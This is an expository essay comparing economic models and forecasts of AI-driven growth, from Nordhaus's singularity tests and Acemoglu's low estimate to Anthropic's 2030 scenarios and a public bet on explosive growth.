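*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, is about the pace of technology more than GDP. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Human research effort grows slowly, while the capacity of AI systems grows very fast, so once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow nearly as fast as AI capacity. Moravec's combined equation relies on the same reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not lead to infinity.

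The returns to research that Davidson and colleagues use for the general economy give a rough idea of what this would take. At 1.3% a year, total factor productivity grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a century. With returns of 0.32, achieving that growth would require cumulative research effort to rise almost sixtyfold, or by about 50% a year for ten years. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown much faster than this, but the calculation assumes that computing power can replace researchers in every field, including those that depend on slow experiments.

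MacAskill and Moorhouse's main addition is a list of what they call grand challenges, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, a race to claim resources in space, and the question of how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Institutions would have to deal with these in quick succession while working at human speed. People could leave some to more capable AI later, but others might require decisions before such AI was available or trustworthy. These challenges could arise without a mathematical singularity or continually accelerating growth.

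### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth in general intelligence, until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level. He distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration.

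He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that four obstacles make it less likely to be true. One is that good ideas get harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond get harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

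Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated and the rest could not be reduced, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Physical limits also rule out some improvements, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last obstacle is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

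Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not overcome these obstacles. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by arguing that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person but designed a computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about growth many steps later. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

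Bostrom defends accelerating progress with a model in which AI's rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement needs. His hyperbolic curve requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. He bases this on Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But chip research rose 18-fold, so effort was not constant.

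### How far growth models answer him

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's evidence is correct, but in an economist's model the same evidence implies returns to research of about five. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. The low automation thresholds that Davidson and colleagues calculate are based on this figure for returns, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if λ is one. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip capacity. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are strong enough, and estimates for software fall on both sides of that threshold.

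The argument from performance depends on the scale on which performance is measured. The Elo scale for chess is logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of winning against the same opponent. Linear growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But it does not settle the matter, because the computing power behind AI has also grown exponentially and the length of a task is an imperfect measure of intelligence.

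Many growth models include the number of AI workers but no measure of their intelligence. Research could therefore accelerate enormously even if Thorstad is right that no machine will soon surpass humans in intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice.

His bottleneck argument is stronger. It applies the weak-links argument to computing, and its arithmetic is the same as in the formula for perfect automation when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Chips for experiments are one plausible bottleneck. Such bottlenecks limit how far progress goes unless AI can remove them too.

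If Thorstad is right, the consequences for longtermists are large. Bostrom's argument for an AI catastrophe relies on one project pulling far ahead of all others within days or months. With slower growth, rivals and governments would have time to respond, and anyone predicting a catastrophe would need to show how less powerful systems could cause one. Thorstad's view weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument less, because a tenfold increase in the speed of research would be enough for most of it.

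### Where the predictions differ

The table compares three positions. Jones and Tonetti represent the economists who stress weak links, although other economists expect faster change.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Kurzweil | Davidson, Karnofsky, MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of faster growth | Machines taking over more tasks | Ever cheaper information technology | AI that replaces workers and researchers |
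| Growth before AI can do most work | Close to 2% | Already rising, and doubling every decade | No clear rise needed |
| Growth afterwards | Held back by the last human tasks, perhaps for decades | So fast that it looks infinite to unenhanced people | Possibly 30% a year or more, or a century of progress in about a decade |
| Place of humans | Work on the remaining tasks | Merge with machines | Depends on decisions made during the transition |

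Ordinary growth in the 2020s is strong evidence against Kurzweil's economic forecast. It is much weaker evidence against Davidson's, because Davidson predicts an acceleration only once machines can replace people in most work. Someone who doubts Davidson's forecast therefore has to argue about how far automation will go or what would limit output afterwards.

Longtermists and economists can also agree on the probabilities and still reach different practical conclusions. For a policymaker who cares mainly about average income over the next 20 years, a 10% chance of explosive growth is a reason to adjust a forecast. Karnofsky thinks explosive growth could determine who holds power for centuries, and in that case a 10% chance is a reason to start preparing now.

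## How an approaching singularity would show in economic data

If growth were about to accelerate, other economic statistics should start to change. Nordhaus used a growth model to work out which ones, tested them on American data in 2015, revised the tests in 2017 and published the final paper in a journal in 2021. Another test uses interest rates, which depend on people's expectations.

### Nordhaus's model

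The model has two inputs. One is information capital, meaning computers, software and whatever else improves as quickly as they do. The other is labour, which also stands for every remaining input. Output is

Y = F(A × K, L)

where A is the productivity of capital alone, not TFP. If A grows by 10% a year, the same machines do 10% more work each year. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more capital.

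The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If it is below one, information capital becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls to zero, and income per person stops growing. If it is exactly one, growth is steady. If it is above one, capital's share approaches 100% and the economy eventually runs on machines alone, with

growth rate = h + s × q − δ

This is the earlier formula for full automation plus h, the growth rate of A. Output per unit of capital, q, also grows at rate h, so the growth rate rises without limit.

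In the main simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, A grows by 10% a year and the number of workers is constant. Nordhaus takes growth above 20% a year as the start of a singularity, and growth passes that level at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Growth goes off his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income is close to zero.

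The build-up takes decades because the elasticity, 1.25, is only slightly above one. At that elasticity, 1% more effective capital (A × K) raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by 0.2%. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio has to rise sixfold, which takes about 7,800 times as much effective capital.

Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could speed up growth by shifting their spending towards fast-improving goods. At most, this would raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector. He checked 89 categories of American consumer spending back to 1929 and found a slight shift away from these goods, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

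### The six tests

The table gives the 2017 version of the tests.

| What to measure | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous, close to one |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, by 0.47 points a year since 2000 |
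| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | No, it had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but more than a century from 80% |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Speeds up because statistics miss better computers | No |

The last test addresses the objection that official figures hide the gains from computing. If statisticians underestimated how much airlines' computers had improved, for example, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries. Only makers of computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year. The test can't detect free benefits to consumers, but he calculated that these were too small to matter much.

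The elasticity is the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate. Using American data for 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus got 1.08 when he assumed that technical progress favoured neither input, and 0.66 when he allowed it to steadily favour one of them. The first estimate implies eventual acceleration and the second implies stagnation.

He extended the trends in the two positive tests and concluded that a singularity was about a century away, if it was coming at all. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, tested capital prices and wages instead of the elasticity and mismeasurement. Those tests were also negative, because the price of most capital was falling only slowly and wage growth was slowing.

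In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one, which counts further against the model. He also noted that many other economic models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better. Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links is a good candidate, because it fits the record of steady growth but can still produce an explosion.

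### Productivity and capital's share in 2026

Productivity growth has risen since Nordhaus wrote, but not by much. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

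Productivity growth has improved since 2019, but that period begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. Growth is also no faster than it was during the computer boom of the late 1990s. The figures also change after publication. In March, BLS (2026) raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because it had overestimated hours worked in 2024 and 2025.

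Labour's share of output in the same sector was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the previous quarter, presumably before a revision. Nordhaus defines capital's share as everything that does not go to labour, so it is now about 47%. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2097, close to the 2100 he projected with a decade less data.

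A broader measure, the share of all American income paid as wages and benefits, also fell, from about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). The decline sped up in the 2000s, long before generative AI, and the article lists weaker unions, globalisation and corporate consolidation among the causes. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of automation by AI.

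Wages are not accelerating as they do in Nordhaus's simulation. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year. This counts against Nordhaus's model more than against a singularity, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can stagnate or collapse while output soars.

### Building data centres and using them

AI now has a large effect on GDP, so far mostly because companies are building data centres. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians count the whole sum as investment and subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if nobody ever uses the data centre. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to growth. Using the data centre, however, can add to output every year and should make the firms that use AI more productive.

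The building boom is easy to see. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives these first official estimates of annual growth rates for the third quarter.

| Kind of investment | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 37.4% |
| Software | 9.6% |
| Research and development | 7.5% |
| All business investment | 12.7% |
| Housing | −3.3% |

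Part of this spending displaces other investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centres displaced home building. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. It also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to gains in share prices. This is another way that AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively.

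Total growth in the quarter is less certain than these figures suggest. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate from 3.4% to 4.3% on 25 November in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Rio Times, in *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), attributes much of the change to revised software prices and says the figure may change again. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that current estimates of fourth-quarter growth have fallen to 2.9%.

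There is much less evidence of gains from using AI. In the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives had noticed no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, though AI should help other sectors first. Economy-wide productivity growth may include some benefit from AI, but it also reflects more equipment per worker and strong demand.

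Information capital's share of all capital is probably rising, since investment in it is growing much faster than total investment. But some of the rise in its value reflects scarcity. The National Memo reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. In Nordhaus's model, information capital's share rises because computing gets cheaper and firms substitute it for other inputs. He found that after 2000, computers' share of capital shrank even though their price kept falling. Jones and Tonetti likewise found that computers earned a falling share of income. Firms are now buying far more computers at higher prices, so demand has risen, but that does not show how well computers substitute for other inputs.

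### What interest rates should show

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and may want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders demand a higher return, so real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise before output changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this as a test of whether financial markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up growth or threaten human survival.

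The standard equation is

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where, as before, ρ measures impatience and η how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and η is one, the interest rate is 3% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 31% when it grows by 30%.

Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. An investor who believed the second could profit by betting that rates would rise.

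The size of the effect depends heavily on how confident investors are. In the table below, an explosion means ten years of 2% growth followed by twenty years of 30% growth, and ρ and η are the same as above.

| Chance of an explosion that investors expect | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

The interest rate barely responds to a 10% chance of a growth explosion because people value a bond mainly for the futures in which they will need the money. After an explosion they would be about 230 times richer and an extra dollar would hardly matter, but if growth stayed ordinary it would matter as much as usual. Replacing the explosion with extinction gives the same figures for probabilities up to 50%. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is nearly certain, but weak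 evidence that they dismiss it.

According to the National Memo, the ten-year US Treasury rate has risen by roughly one percentage point over the past year, and most observers attribute the increase mainly to AI spending. If the whole increase were in the real rate and came from fear of extinction, it would imply about a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. But companies borrowing to build data centres would push rates up even if nobody expected a singularity. The Treasury rate also includes expected inflation, and consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October. The National Memo's author suspects that investors simply expect the central bank to keep its own rate higher.

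Economists also disagree about whether interest rates should rise at all. Maresca (2025) finds that belief in transformative AI could push them up well before any breakthrough, even though households save more because wealth would bring a strategic advantage. But in the model from a later paper by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

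The two results are easier to reconcile if incomes can diverge. Average consumption may rise sharply while many people lose their wages, and people who fear losing theirs would want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI brought new goods as well as more of the old ones, an extra dollar might keep more of its value to the rich, and interest rates would rise by less. Nordhaus says in passing that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his own equations suggest they would rise, since each unit of capital produces more and more.

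### Which signs would come early

Nordhaus expected any takeover of the economy by machines to "flash warning signals", leaving people time to prepare. The amount of time depends on the model. On a hyperbolic path like the one in the first section, output becomes infinite 20 years after growth reaches 5% a year, and five years after it reaches 20%. Growth accelerates more slowly in Nordhaus's simulation, but the simulation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines and people stays constant.

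His own example of airline pilots suggests that the change could be more abrupt. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. If the last step matters most, data from the earlier steps are little help in predicting when it will come. Estimates of the elasticity would be especially late, because they require decades of data, which would mostly describe an economy that still needed people.

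Capital's share of income could also rise late. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten machines per worker, labour keeps most of its share until machines can do more than four fifths of tasks, and then loses it quickly. Productivity growth would respond sooner, but a rise from 2% to 3% would be hard to recognise for several years. Revisions have recently changed official estimates for a single quarter by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points within weeks or months.

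Investment should rise first. In GATE, most of the spending on AI comes before AI produces much of value. But a bubble would also start with rising investment, as the dot-com boom did. A more informative sign would be computing getting cheaper again while its share of business income kept rising for several years. That would mean firms were finding new uses for computers faster than the price fell, which Nordhaus's substitution tests are designed to detect. Unexplained productivity gains in industries that use AI, such as law, insurance and software, would be even stronger evidence, but they would appear only after AI had begun to raise growth.

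## Forecasts of AI-driven growth and why they differ

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade or so range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham (2025) collected 14 of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Most of those from economists and public institutions lie between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 0.15 points, and the bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5.

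People at AI companies expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite figures of 10% to 15% a year from Amodei and 30% or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in the decade would require only about 15% a year. Imas writes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that Musk has also predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months.

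Part of the gap is because the figures measure different things. Goldman Sachs and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) both assume that AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Cunningham lists the BIS forecast at 2.5 points because it is for GDP, which also rises when firms invest more. The two highest figures, 18 points from Korinek and Suh and 30 from Epoch AI's GATE model, are for scenarios in which AI becomes able to do all work. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect 30% growth in the United States within ten years.

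### How Acemoglu reaches a low figure

The lowest estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of all costs.

Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of American tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that labour costs on the automated tasks would fall by 27%. Labour is about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so

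gain in TFP = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

That is 0.07% a year over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder ones lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The International Monetary Fund uses almost the same inputs for Europe but assumes the gains arrive within five years, and estimates 0.2% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel interpret the evidence on each input differently and get 0.68% a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to how widely firms will use language models.

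The calculation also leaves out faster research and new products. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, objects that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI "will not be doing new things".

The formula cannot produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task and eliminated all labour costs, the gain would be 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for AI that resembles the systems of 2023 but unreliable for AI that can do most work.

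### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

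The AI company employees therefore gave the same median forecast as the economists. The very high forecasts in Cunningham's collection come from insiders who chose to publish their views and who may not be typical of their colleagues.

The survey also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms have adopted it.

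| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Years of research done in months or days |
| Physical work | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |

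On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. If progress is rapid, they expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the expert groups together expect about 4%. The experts also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

By late 2026, AI progress fit different scenarios in different fields. In mathematics, it already fit the rapid scenario. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward. In AI research, people still directed most of the work. Driverless cars were still spreading gradually, short of the moderate scenario. AI progress has also sped up since the survey. Hyperdimensional's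 *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Faster progress might not change the growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement.

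The survey's design probably exaggerates this result. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate growth in three scenarios, based on assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

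Their model starts from much the same formula as Acemoglu's. The gain in TFP is roughly labour's share of income (60%) times the share of tasks done with AI, times the productivity gain on each task (measured as a logarithm). The table compares the two sets of inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
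| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 37% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Time to reach it | 10 years | By 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |

The modest scenario's gain is therefore almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate, but it arrives sooner. The extreme scenario's gain is about 19 times as large because every input is higher and the inputs multiply.

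GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to higher returns by adding capital. The next table gives the results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
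| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario requires AI to spread very quickly. The model starts with AI involved in about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026, so AI use would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Under the adoption curves, the share of tasks done with AI rises from about 17% to 30% in the last year alone, which explains most of that year's growth. Such jumps could not continue for long, because AI in the model can do only cognitive work, which is 62% of the total.

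The result also depends on how easily firms can add capital. If the supply of capital responded much less to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% above its path without AI, instead of 32%. If firms could get all the capital they wanted at today's returns, GDP would be 43% above that path.

Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, partly because physical tasks slow research down. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

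Anthropic published the study through its Anthropic Institute and has a commercial interest in how powerful the public expects AI to become. Korinek is the company's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies another co-author, Peter McCrory, as an Anthropic economist. The study also uses records of how people use Claude to estimate which tasks AI affects today. But the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can enter different numbers in an online version.

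Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. Median growth in the results was 5.3% a year, about twice the 2.5% that the public forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey. The two surveys used different samples and asked about different dates, but the gap still suggests that many people who expect AI to do a lot of work do not forecast fast growth.

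### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas think annual growth of 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%. The higher rate would require all five of their conditions: fast automation throughout the economy, continued spending on what machines make, enough buyers and investment for the extra output, limited damage from cyberattacks, and explosive growth in technology from automated research.

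An outcome that requires several conditions can be unlikely even if each condition is plausible. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. They are probably not independent, since AI that could quickly automate the whole economy would also be good at research.

A short burst of growth also seems possible without automated research. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with faster research contributing almost nothing. Explosive technology growth matters more for sustaining that rate for many years.

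### Who would buy the output

The condition about buyers could fail if automation cut wages. The writer Martin Ford, whom Imas quotes, argues that full automation would undermine mass markets because the people who buy the products depend on wages.

Ford's argument is incomplete because every dollar of output is still somebody's income. If workers stop receiving it, machine owners receive it instead. Demand falls short only if the owners do not spend the money and firms do not invest it.

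Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Workers earn 60 and spend it all, while owners earn 40, spend half and save the rest. Firms invest the 20 units owners save, so total spending is 100 and everything sells. Automation then moves 30 units of income from workers to owners.

| | Before | After, if investment rises | After, at first, if investment stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by workers | 60 | 30 | 30 |
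| Spending by owners | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Investment by firms | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Total spending | 100 | 100 | 85 |

In the last column, firms cannot sell 15 units of what they make. They cut production, which lowers incomes and reduces spending again. If nothing else changed, output would settle at 57, even though the economy could still produce 100.

Most growth models rule this out by assuming that firms invest whatever people save, so more saving means faster growth. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gets either figure from the same model, depending on how saving responds to automation. But extra saving raises growth only if firms want to invest it, and they will build new factories only if they expect to sell the products.

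Governments and central banks could prevent much of the shortfall in demand. A central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, although rates cannot fall far below zero. A government can tax owners and give the money to people who will spend it. The investment firm Citadel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), argues that a lasting collapse in demand would happen only if AI were adopted much faster and replaced almost all workers, computing power grew without limit, the government did not respond, and there was hardly any new investment.

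Imas illustrates the extreme case with an island where the owners have everything they want, so they leave their machines idle. Real owners seem unlikely to run out of uses for money, since they could pay for space travel or medical research once they had all the houses and cars they wanted. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to cause slumps during the transition than to limit growth permanently. Even a slump of a few years could keep growth below 10% for much of the period that Moll and Imas have in mind.

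### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Some models produce double-digit growth well before AI can do everything. In Epoch AI's GATE model, with default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires 50% to 70%. Anthropic's model produces 15% growth when about 30% of tasks are done with AI. GATE's result is less convincing because the model assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots.

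In a 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that an economy can build factories and move workers into new jobs fast enough to sustain double-digit growth. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had periods of such growth while they were catching up with richer countries. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the United States would have to develop and deploy AI for the first time.

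Moll and Imas's condition about research is also disputed. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, while Imas and the economist Luis Garicano conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has also bet on slower growth, staking $240,000 with one other person against $60,000 from MacAskill and two others. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier.

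At these odds, a bet on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20%. MacAskill could therefore make the bet while thinking that fast growth by 2033 will probably not happen. Someone who won this bet might value the money less, because people would be much richer by then. MacAskill avoids this problem because any winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

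The bet is on a narrower claim than the one in Moll and Imas's essay. Moll could win even if growth reached 12% a year in 2032, although he and Imas called growth above 10% extremely unlikely. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, the side betting on fast growth would win in 2030. GDP is also an imperfect measure, since it can miss gains from new and nearly free goods.

### Why the two sides fail to persuade each other

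Discussion has done little to narrow the gap. Clancy's essay *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) describes two experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one, a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 5%, and the AI experts' was 25%. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, and the AI experts' was still 25%.

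In the second experiment, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

Clancy thinks people mostly keep the beliefs they started with because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions, and readers can choose the assumptions they find plausible.

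Probability theory supports this explanation. Suppose a new finding is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is if not. Someone who starts at 5% should move to about 10%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%. Both have responded correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To move the first person from 5% to 50%, the finding would have to be 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

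People's starting beliefs depend partly on which history they consider relevant. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) examines the common argument that growth has jumped before and could do so again. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast.

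Clancy points out that growth varied a lot from year to year before the Industrial Revolution. Years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, because that meant growth of only 0.7%. Ten times today's average would be about 20%, far outside the experience of rich countries. Clancy therefore measures the change during the Industrial Revolution against the usual variation between years. By this measure, an equally large change today would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8%.

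This is a useful reply to anyone who treats a tenfold acceleration as normal, but the benchmark is open to question. Much of the variation in early growth came from good and bad harvests, which cancel out over time, so the size of those swings is weak evidence about how far a new technology could change the average growth rate for a century.
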